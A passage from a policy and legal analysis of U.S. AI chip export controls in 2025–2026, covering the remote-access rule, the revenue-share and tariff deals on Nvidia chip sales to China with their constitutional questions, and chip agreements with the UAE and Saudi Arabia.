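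The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the problem more than a year later, in its May 31, 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS wrote that the headquarters requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. Only the rule's "new compliance requirements" had gone unenforced.

BIS had a reasonable legal argument, since nobody had repealed the 2023 requirement. But exporters could reasonably believe that BIS was not enforcing it, because Kessler's instruction covered the Diffusion Rule as a whole. Less than three weeks before the guidance, GAO's lawyers had called the instruction a "blanket non-enforcement policy". The move between sections had also made the requirement harsher, because an exporter could now break it unknowingly. The 2023 version applied only when the exporter knew that the buyer had a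 Chinese parent, but the new section applied regardless, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

| Transaction | What the regulations required | What BIS did |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips to a company in China | License | Enforced throughout |
| Advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | License, under the Diffusion Rule | Announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce |
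| The most powerful chips to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | License, under a 2023 requirement that the Diffusion Rule had moved | Left unclear until May 31, 2026, then confirmed that it would enforce |
| Controlled model weights | License, under the Diffusion Rule | Announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce |

The number of chips that reached Chinese companies this way is uncertain. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the best American chips might have been going to Chinese subsidiaries for almost a year. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, blamed the non-enforcement policy for the gap. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* reported his argument and a claim that the buyers had acquired hundreds of thousands of chips. It suggested that the gap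 could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. The rise is weak evidence by itself, because American and Malaysian companies were also building data centers in Malaysia.

BIS told genuine data center operators that they could keep using the chips until further notice, and it did not try to undo the sales. It also reminded exporters how to report their own violations. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes the reminder as a possible sign of tougher enforcement.

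### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, as part of a much larger interim final rule on remote access. That rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is 132 pages long and amends ten parts of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS released it on November 15 and 16, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19.

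Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before BIS released the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. That Singapore-based company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the rule was long enough that it was probably well advanced before Huang resigned, and lawyers at the firm Wiley described it as "long-awaited". The scandal, or the upcoming meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, may have affected the rule's timing more than its content.

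BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in another country. The new rule restricts this practice without declaring that a rental is an export. It requires a license to ship advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo.

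This drafting helps the government against a challenger who argues that a rental customer receives no item, because a shipped chip is plainly an item. The government's position is weaker once the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster explained that BIS also requires a license if an operator later switches the chips to serving Chinese customers above the limit, even if that operator had no part in the original sale. The EAR already define a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the idea is not new, but it extends export control well beyond the original shipment.

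The requirement applies above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. That is roughly 760 H200s, which have a TPP of 15,800 each, or 95 of the eight-chip servers in which they are often sold. It is also about 333 B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and a fifth rack would put an operator over the limit.

A cluster of 760 chips is small for a leading AI developer but large enough to train a useful model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has about the same TPP as the H200. At that rate, 760 chips would need about five months. The limit would therefore mainly make it harder for a Chinese company to rent enough chips to compete at the frontier.

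Splitting the work between buildings may not avoid the limit. Suppose an operator has 500 H200s serving Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site has a TPP of 7.9 million, which is below the limit. If the sites share resources and balance their workloads over a network, BIS treats them as linked and adds their TPPs, for a total of 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider separating the computers they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also singled out the method of adding up chips as a subject for public comments.

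BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, reasoning that they pose less of a security threat. The exemption spares much of the ordinary business of Chinese internet companies. It will also be hard to enforce, because the same chips can run a recommender and train a model on the same day.

The rule now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert the chips. The rule also restored the license requirements that had applied to China, Russia and much of the Middle East before the Diffusion Rule. The secretary of commerce can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

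The license requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS can defend the distinction because an American parent is easier to investigate and punish, but the distinction also gives the American company a considerable commercial advantage. The exemption does not appear to cover the data center requirement, which applies worldwide, so renting 1,000 of those H200s to a Chinese customer would still require a license.

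Installing an American chip in a data center inside the United States involves no export. Blocking remote access to chips there would take some other authority, such as the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would bring remote access under export control law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face new license requirements, a lower status in the export control system and import restrictions. ECRA does not authorize import restrictions, so the administration would need authority from another statute to impose them. The threat still gives American negotiators leverage in talks with Malaysia or Brazil.

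A data center operator that was providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before November 19 must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". BIS apparently intends to punish operators by cutting off their supply of new chips, which may be easier to defend than fining them for continuing to use chips they acquired lawfully. But BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier remote access arrangements, and Morrison Foerster considered those claims contestable. An operator may therefore worry that applying for a license will draw attention to its past business.

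Comments are due by January 19, 2027, 29 days before operators must hold a license under the rule. If commenters persuade BIS that its method of adding up chips is wrong, BIS will have those 29 days to correct the rule. Exporters of new chips had no such interval, apart from a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already in transit.

**Chip factories, and what remains of the Diffusion Rule.** Foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs, must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is in a country of concern. This should make it harder for a Chinese designer to order its own AI chips from a foundry abroad. BIS also removed the control on model weights. It kept the Diffusion Rule's worldwide extension of U.S. controls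 to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, as well as a license exception that supports chip manufacturing.

### Who wrote it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a press release that the rule had been written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for coordinating security policy. Agencies often take text from one another, but they rarely announce that someone else wrote their regulation. BIS did not explain why it did so.

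Treasury is not among the four departments the president is supposed to rely on under ECRA. He can still ask it to draft a rule, because Congress gave the power to control exports to him. The Act requires him to use that power mainly through Commerce, which kept its formal role by issuing the rule, although the main choices had apparently been made elsewhere. A company that wants a different threshold has to send its comments to BIS and hope they persuade officials at Treasury and the White House.

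Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*. Although Commerce lost control of the drafting, it could therefore still make the rule much stricter or looser through its licensing decisions, unless the White House directs those too.

### Speed and notice

The best case for leaving chip controls to the executive is that BIS can write detailed rules and correct them quickly. It can decide whether two networked buildings count as one data center, for example, see how companies respond and publish a correction within weeks. Congress would have to pass another bill to fix a threshold it got wrong.

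The executive branch does not always act as fast as it can. BIS kept its position on cloud computing for almost 18 years, long after it was clear that Chinese companies could rent access to chips they could not import. It also took 18 months to remove a rule it had denounced in a press release. Some of the delay may reflect disagreement inside the government, which outsiders find harder to see than a stalled bill and much harder to influence.

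Frequent rule changes are expensive for anyone planning a data center, which can take years to build. In January 2025, a Malaysian company learned that its suppliers would need licenses starting in May. Two days before the requirement was due to take effect, BIS told them they could disregard it. In November 2026, BIS imposed a license requirement that named Malaysia and took effect the day it was published. A company that ordered its buildings between those two announcements may now have no chips to put in them.

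Poor notice also weakened the controls. If the reports about Chinese subsidiaries are right, chips went to the companies BIS most wanted to keep them from, because exporters could not tell which half of a section still applied. BIS could have prevented this in May 2025 with a short rule that deleted the worldwide requirement and returned the 2023 requirement to its original place.

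## Chip sales to China in return for payment

BIS can attach conditions to an export license, usually about who will use the item and for what. In August 2025 the Trump administration added payment as a condition, agreeing to license sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. Four months later it offered to license the far more powerful H200 for 25%. The president settled the terms with Nvidia in both cases.

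### The H20

The license requirement of April 2025 left Nvidia with a chip it had designed for China but could not freely sell there. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had committed to buy. In July the administration assured Nvidia that it would get licenses. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for the reversal in meetings at the White House and in Beijing. Nvidia's rival AMD won the same concession for its MI308 chip.

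BIS approved the sales in August, after Huang met Trump. Newspapers then reported that both companies would give the government 15% of the revenue. Trump told reporters that he asked for 20% and Huang bargained him down. The H20 had not changed since April, so the reversal did not depend on Nvidia making it safer to sell.

Nvidia told investors later in August that officials expected to receive the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. If Nvidia had kept the money, the government could have revoked its licenses but would have had trouble suing for payment. Little money was at stake in the end, because Nvidia's H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

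### The H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% share. The H200 has more than six times the H20's total processing performance, and until then BIS had reviewed applications to sell it to China under a presumption of denial. Trump said "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

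This time the White House explained how it would collect the money:

1. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. The seller brings the chip into the United States and pays a tariff of 25% of its value.
3. An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chip to confirm that it is within BIS's performance limits.
4. The seller ships the chip to a Chinese buyer under a license from BIS.

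The BIS rule of January 2026, which moved the H200 to case-by-case review, required the testing but did not mention the payment. Trump imposed the tariff separately, in a proclamation on January 14. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security.

The tariff has so many exemptions that it may apply to almost nothing except chips bound for other countries. Importers owe nothing on chips for American data centers, research, repairs, startups, public agencies, or consumer and industrial products, and the secretary of commerce can exempt further domestic uses. The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, described the covered chips as those "not intended for use in the United States". Customs law usually lets importers reclaim most of the duty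 on goods they re-export. Such a refund would have returned nearly everything Nvidia paid, but a client note on the legal analysis site Mondaq warned companies to treat the 25% as a cost even for chips they were re-exporting to China.

The tariff proclamation covers much the same chips as the BIS rule, but the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent observed in *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* that the proclamation draws no explicit connection to export licensing. Industry executives told the Financial Times that the government designed the tariff partly to protect the arrangement from legal challenge (Williams, Acton and colleagues, 2026, *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales*).

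Replacing the 15% share of H20 sales with a tariff helped the government in several ways. No statute authorized the share, but Congress has authorized duties under Section 232. Customs collects the tariff when a chip arrives, so the government can deny that it is taxing an export. It can also deny that BIS is charging for a license, because BIS never handles the money. The choice of statute also proved fortunate a month later, when the Supreme Court's tariff decision contrasted IEEPA with Section 232, which does authorize duties.

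### Is it really an import tariff?

Section 232 allows tariffs that adjust imports, but here the government may have created imports in order to tax them. Nvidia had little reason to bring China-bound chips through the United States until BIS required testing there. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that the testing is widely accepted to be a way for the government to collect its 25%.

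The tariff also does little to address the findings behind it. The secretary of commerce had found that the United States made too few chips and depended on foreign suppliers, but the tariff applies to chips that stop in the country only briefly for a laboratory test.

The government could reasonably reply that a company can avoid the tariff by making its chips in the United States, so the tariff rewards domestic production even when the customer is Chinese. The tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the country, if their use falls outside the exemptions. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Section 232 covers license fees as well as ordinary duties, and judges have traditionally given presidents some deference under tariff laws, though *Loper Bright* may have weakened that tradition.

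### The ban on taxing exports

The Constitution's Export Clause states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates wanted it because their states depended on exporting crops such as tobacco and rice, and they feared that a northern majority would tax those exports. The clause binds Congress as well as the president, so if the 25% payment is an export tax, Congress cannot make it constitutional by passing a law.

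The Supreme Court has applied the clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), IBM sought a refund of the federal tax it had paid on insurance from foreign insurers for goods it was shipping abroad. The government argued that the tax should be allowed because it did not single out exports. The Court ruled for IBM by six votes to two, holding that the clause forbids even a general tax if it falls on goods in the course of export.

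In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), U.S. Shoe sought a refund of harbor maintenance charges it had paid on exports. Congress had required shippers to pay 0.125% of the value of their cargo. The government argued that this was a user fee, which the Export Clause permits. All nine justices disagreed, because the value of a cargo has little to do with how much a ship uses a harbor.

That reasoning would make it hard to defend the chip tariff as a user fee. The tariff is also a percentage of value, and a chip does not cost more to test when it sells for more. The administration does not appear to have tried this defense, according to the Congressional Research Service.

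Its better argument is that the tariff falls on imports. The tariff may also not cover every exported chip, since an American-made chip could go to China untaxed. The Court has upheld a tax on a company's whole net income that came mostly from exporting, so a tax is not invalid merely because it costs exporters money.

A challenger would answer that Nvidia pays this tariff because its chips are going to China. Nvidia would owe nothing on the same chips if they were going to a data center in Texas. A court could treat the testing stop as part of a journey from Taiwan to China, and under *IBM* even a general tax is invalid when it falls on goods already in the course of export. The challenger seems to have the stronger argument as long as the exemptions cover nearly all domestic uses, though the Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain.

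Requiring H200s to pass through the United States on their way to China may even have created a problem that the H20 deal could have avoided. The clause protects articles exported "from any State". If Nvidia had shipped H20s straight from Taiwan to China, they would never have been in a state, and the government could have argued that the clause did not apply.

### The ban on license fees

The second objection is based on ECRA. Under section 4815(c) of Title 50, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Courts do not appear to have interpreted this provision yet.

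On a narrow reading, the ban on export license fees stops BIS from charging applicants for paperwork. A company whose application to sell H200s is refused pays no tariff, so the government could argue that the payment has nothing to do with considering the application. It could also argue that the tariff is imposed under a different statute and might apply to chips that need no license.

Opponents can point to the words "in connection with", which are broad enough to cover a charge imposed under another law. The tariff and the BIS rule came out within two days of each other, cover mostly the same chips and implement the same announcement. It would also be strange for Congress to forbid a small charge for reviewing an application but allow a very large one for approving it.

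The ban on fees was a greater threat to the H20 deal, in which the company promised a share of its revenue directly in exchange for the license, without a tariff. A plaintiff would still have to meet the "clear and mandatory" test from the Changji Esquel case. The ban is mandatory, but it is arguable whether it clearly covers a share of sales, and any doubt would favor the government.

### Who could sue

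IBM and U.S. Shoe clearly had the right to sue because they sought refunds of money they had paid. Nvidia or AMD could also sue for a refund after paying the tariff. U.S. Shoe sued in the Court of International Trade, which hears disputes over customs duties, and a chip company could try that court too. It could then challenge the tariff without also having to challenge a BIS decision.

But a company that won a ruling that the government could not take 25% might lose its licenses, because BIS could stop approving the sales. Nvidia has shown no wish to take that risk. When Trump signed the proclamation, a company spokesperson said "We applaud President Trump's decision", according to ARY News' *Trump strikes 25% tariff on Nvidia’s H200 AI chips bound for China* (2026).

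Other plaintiffs would struggle to establish standing, the legal right to bring a case. A Chinese customer might have paid a higher price because of the tariff but did not pay the tariff itself. Critics of the sales might gain nothing by winning, because ending the payment would not necessarily end the sales.

Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, claiming that ECRA forbids the government to require payments in connection with a license. They asked for company records, which shareholders of Delaware companies often seek before suing directors. They did not ask the judge to cancel the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service concluded that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may decide in practice whether a president can make such deals.

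### How many chips China received

The best figures on licenses come from Congress. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish confidential licensing data. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

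The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and covered both Nvidia and AMD chips. Tencent received permission to buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Some of the approved buyers, however, were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

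Licenses also don't reliably indicate how many chips were delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026) notes that the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China, just over 2% of its reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion. That share was up from under 1% in the second quarter.

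Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive when Huang resigned, told investors on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China and expected to sell none there in the next quarter. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The government's income from the H200 is harder to establish. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion would be $600 million if Customs valued the chips at their sale price. That is about half a day's revenue for Nvidia, which took in $115.8 billion that quarter. The true figure could be lower, because an importer may declare less than the final price. It could be higher if Nvidia paid the tariff on chips it has not yet sold.

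There may be many such chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, pending permission to enter mainland China, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That estimate is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, far too little for an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the estimate is too high.

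### Why Beijing held them back

Nvidia said the licenses had not generated much interest. That was true of the Chinese government, but Chinese companies apparently wanted the chips, judging by the rise in prices. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

Chinese officials allowed some chip imports but withheld approval for large ones because they did not want the country to depend more on American technology. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s over a few months, according to AsiaOne. The technology publication The Information had reported in July that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to train AI models on the H200s and to favor Chinese chips for running them.

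Beijing was less strict about weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American export limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more than fourteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in the quarter to October.

The arrangement needed the Chinese government's approval as well as the US government's. The United States could set the price and grant the licenses, but it could not make China accept the chips, and without imports there was little to tax.

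### The case for charging, and the case against

Supporters can argue that if the government is going to allow a sale anyway, taxpayers may as well benefit from it. A president who can open or close a large market also has something to offer the company and the Chinese government. Huang's argument was about market share. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will find it hard to switch to alternatives, and Chinese chipmakers will have fewer customers.

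Beijing's restrictions on the H200 support part of that argument, since it would have no reason to impose them if it saw no danger of dependence. But they also show how China can limit that danger. It can import some H200s for training, where its own chip industry is weakest, and reserve other work for domestic chips so that the industry still has customers. The 25% tariff makes this easier by raising the price of the American chips, which indicates that keeping Chinese buyers on Nvidia is not the US government's top priority.

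The main objection is that these deals put a price on a security control. A payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. The government has no security reason to restrict a safe sale, and 25% of the proceeds is poor compensation for a dangerous one. According to the Congressional Research Service, this objection was part of former officials' complaint about such deals.

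One possible defense of the payments is that most sales are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, and a charge discourages some of them without a ban. Economists often recommend taxing activities that impose risks on others, but such a tax should reflect the size of the risk. Trump and Huang apparently reached the 15% share by haggling. The share then rose to 25% for a much more powerful chip, which looks like charging more for a more valuable permission.

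Charging also changes the government's incentives, because the Treasury now forgoes revenue whenever BIS rejects a sale on security grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. That does not show that revenue was the motive, since he may have been trying to carry out the president's policy, and BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked to sell. Congress could address the incentive by legislating on whether officials may consider revenue when deciding on a license.

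## Chip agreements with allies and Gulf states

The United States needs other governments to help stop Dutch companies from selling chipmaking machines to China and catch smugglers in Abu Dhabi. A chip seller can pay for a license, but it can't do either of these things. The United States asked the Netherlands and Japan, which make chipmaking equipment, to limit their own exports. It offered the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia access to chips in return for investment and promises to keep the technology secure. Congress did not vote on any of these agreements.

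### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make other essential chipmaking equipment. When BIS restricted exports of American equipment to China in October 2022, Chinese factories could still buy from these companies, so the controls risked costing American firms sales without slowing China much. The Biden administration asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar limits, and they agreed in January 2023.

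The three governments never published the terms of their understanding, which appears to be non-binding. It had practical effect only because each ally then changed its own regulations, which are public. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its control list in July 2023. In September the Netherlands began requiring licenses for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines. It had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. Neither country named China in its new rules.

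Under this arrangement, Dutch officials, not BIS, decide on ASML's license applications under Dutch law. If they approve a sale that the US government opposes, the Netherlands has broken no American rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that controls and licensing still differ between the United States and the governments it has coordinated with.

Washington can apply pressure through its foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS used the rule in 2020 against chips made for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and extended it in December 2024 to more chipmaking equipment. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from that extension because they had comparable controls. The exemption gave both governments a reason to keep those controls, since American ones might otherwise replace them.

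### How the UAE got its chips

The UAE's ties to China had limited its access to American chips under President Biden. Members of Congress worried especially about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had worked with Huawei. American companies could still get licenses for data centers there, and Microsoft had accumulated more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the country under Biden-era approvals, according to Fortune (2025).

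On May 15, 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an "AI Acceleration Partnership". They planned a data center campus that would start at one gigawatt of power and eventually draw five. The public account, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four short paragraphs long and does not give a number of chips. It promises "robust US security standards", easier investment in the United States by Emirati funds, and a working group within 30 days.

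The White House said that under the deal the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Fortune reported that access to chips was also tied to an Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects. The pledge is about two and a half times the UAE's annual economic output, so there is reason to doubt that the country will invest the full amount.

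The best-known figure for the chips came from unnamed officials. The administration at one point planned to approve about 100,000 advanced chips a year, and later as many as 500,000, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). G42 would get a fifth of them. The plan did not authorize exporters to ship any chips.

Chip exports under the May 2025 deal with the UAE needed licenses from BIS. In October, the bureau approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American customers with projects in the UAE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). None of the approved chips were for G42. A month later, Semafor's *Microsoft ships Nvidia chips to UAE after US approval* (2025) described an approval for Microsoft as the first since the deal. The two accounts conflict,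 and the government had not published a list of licenses that would show which was right.

On November 19, Commerce authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. Even if each chip had only the B200's TPP of about 36,000, the total would be about 1.26 billion, which is 105 times the level at which BIS later decided that a data center serving Chinese customers needed a license. G42, or a Chinese company renting the chips, could train a competitive AI model on that many.

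The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Commerce did not publish them, but wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still unsettled when it announced the approval.

G42 built a safeguard called a Regulated Technology Environment, which the UAE's ambassador in Washington was already promoting in May 2025 (Combs, *UAE ambassador promotes technology security of AI acceleration plans with US*, 2025). After the working group met on March 26, 2026, the State Department said the environment was operational. It also reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance" (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).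 The environment presumably controls who can enter a data center and which customers can use its chips, but outsiders have little information to judge it by.

BIS also stations an export control officer in the UAE. These officers visit buyers to check that goods are at the location listed in the license. A visit can confirm that a server is still in its rack, but it is much less useful for identifying who is renting the server remotely from another country. The reporting requirements matter for this reason.

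On May 8, 2026, almost a year after the framework, the ambassador announced that a first delivery of advanced chips had arrived and that more would follow, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He must have meant the first delivery under the new arrangement, or the first for Emirati companies, because Microsoft already had chips in the UAE.

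### Saudi Arabia's smaller share

Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, received the same approval as G42, under similar conditions. Hours before the approval, Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). That was about 17 times the number Commerce went on to authorize.

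Humain's more recent plans are closer to the limit in its license. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced that Humain would deploy about 27,000 chips in phases, starting that quarter. The project would have 84 megawatts of capacity, 50 of them for an American customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that some AMD systems were in use by the end of August. Commerce defined the limit as the *equivalent* of 35,000 Nvidia chips, so AMD's chips may count toward it.

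| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth for G42, according to unnamed officials | 600,000 chips, according to Humain |
| Authorized in November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Other approvals | Several billion dollars' worth for American companies; no license needed for named buyers since July 2026 | No total published |
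| Known to have arrived | More than 21,000 at Microsoft under Biden-era licenses; a first batch by May 2026, number undisclosed | AMD systems in use by August 2026, number undisclosed |

Both Gulf arrangements appear to be non-binding. The White House called the Saudi text a memorandum of understanding, and Commerce called the Emirati one a framework based on "joint commitments". But an agreement is binding if the governments intended it to be, whatever they call it. Judging their intent would require the full texts, which the governments do not appear to have published.

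### Shipments without a license

In July 2026, BIS went much further for the UAE. It stopped requiring licenses for advanced chips going to the UAE government, to G42 and its affiliate Core42, and to eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), does not limit how many chips they can buy.

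The same rule moved the UAE into a group of countries that receive favorable treatment for many other goods, including some military equipment. Under the enforcement policy of the time, that move alone would have exempted most buyers in the UAE from the chip license requirement, though not Chinese-owned ones. BIS prevented this by writing a separate requirement for the UAE and exempting only approved buyers (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). State-owned companies do not qualify automatically, and restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users still apply to all approved buyers.

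A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS. The secretary of commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Departments of Defense and Energy in this process, although both help decide ordinary licenses. A Pentagon official who distrusts an Emirati buyer therefore has less opportunity to stop it from receiving chips.

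Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. They will have to apply again if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, and the rule does not appear to specify how an Abu Dhabi company would do that. The deadline, which the American companies on the list do not have, gives BIS some leverage, much as expiring statutes once gave Congress leverage over presidents.

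BIS issued the rule without taking public comments, as ECRA allows. It also classified the rule as "not significant", which normally exempts a regulation from White House review. BIS estimated that companies would file about 50 fewer license applications a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

Officials justified the change by citing the UAE's own export controls and its help against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also described new revenue for American technology companies. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), BIS promised in one sentence of the rule to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor that has done business with a Trump family company.

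### If a partner breaks its promises

If G42 let a Chinese company secretly use its chips to train a military model, BIS could take G42 off the approved list or let the approval lapse in April. It could also put G42 on the Entity List and seek penalties for any violation of the EAR. These measures target a company under American regulations, so BIS could use them even if the framework with the UAE did not exist.

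None of them would bring the chips back. G42 could keep using the chips for years, although it might have trouble getting replacement parts and technical support. The most effective threat is to stop future deliveries, which works best while the buyer is still waiting for most of its chips. G42 therefore has more to lose in 2026, when most of the campus is unbuilt, than it will once the campus is full.

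A broken investment promise is harder to deal with. If the UAE spent a tenth of what it pledged, no exporter would have violated a license, unless BIS had made the investment a condition of the license. Washington could refuse further licenses to the UAE, but under the July rule G42 no longer has to apply for them, so BIS can't quietly slow down its applications. BIS would have to amend a published rule instead, and accept a public quarrel with a military partner.

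The UAE has no better protection. If BIS cancelled G42's approval for reasons unrelated to security, the UAE could complain and reduce its investments, but it probably could not enforce a non-binding arrangement in a court or tribunal. G42 would face the same exemption from ordinary judicial review that defeated Changji Esquel's challenge.

### Pax Silica

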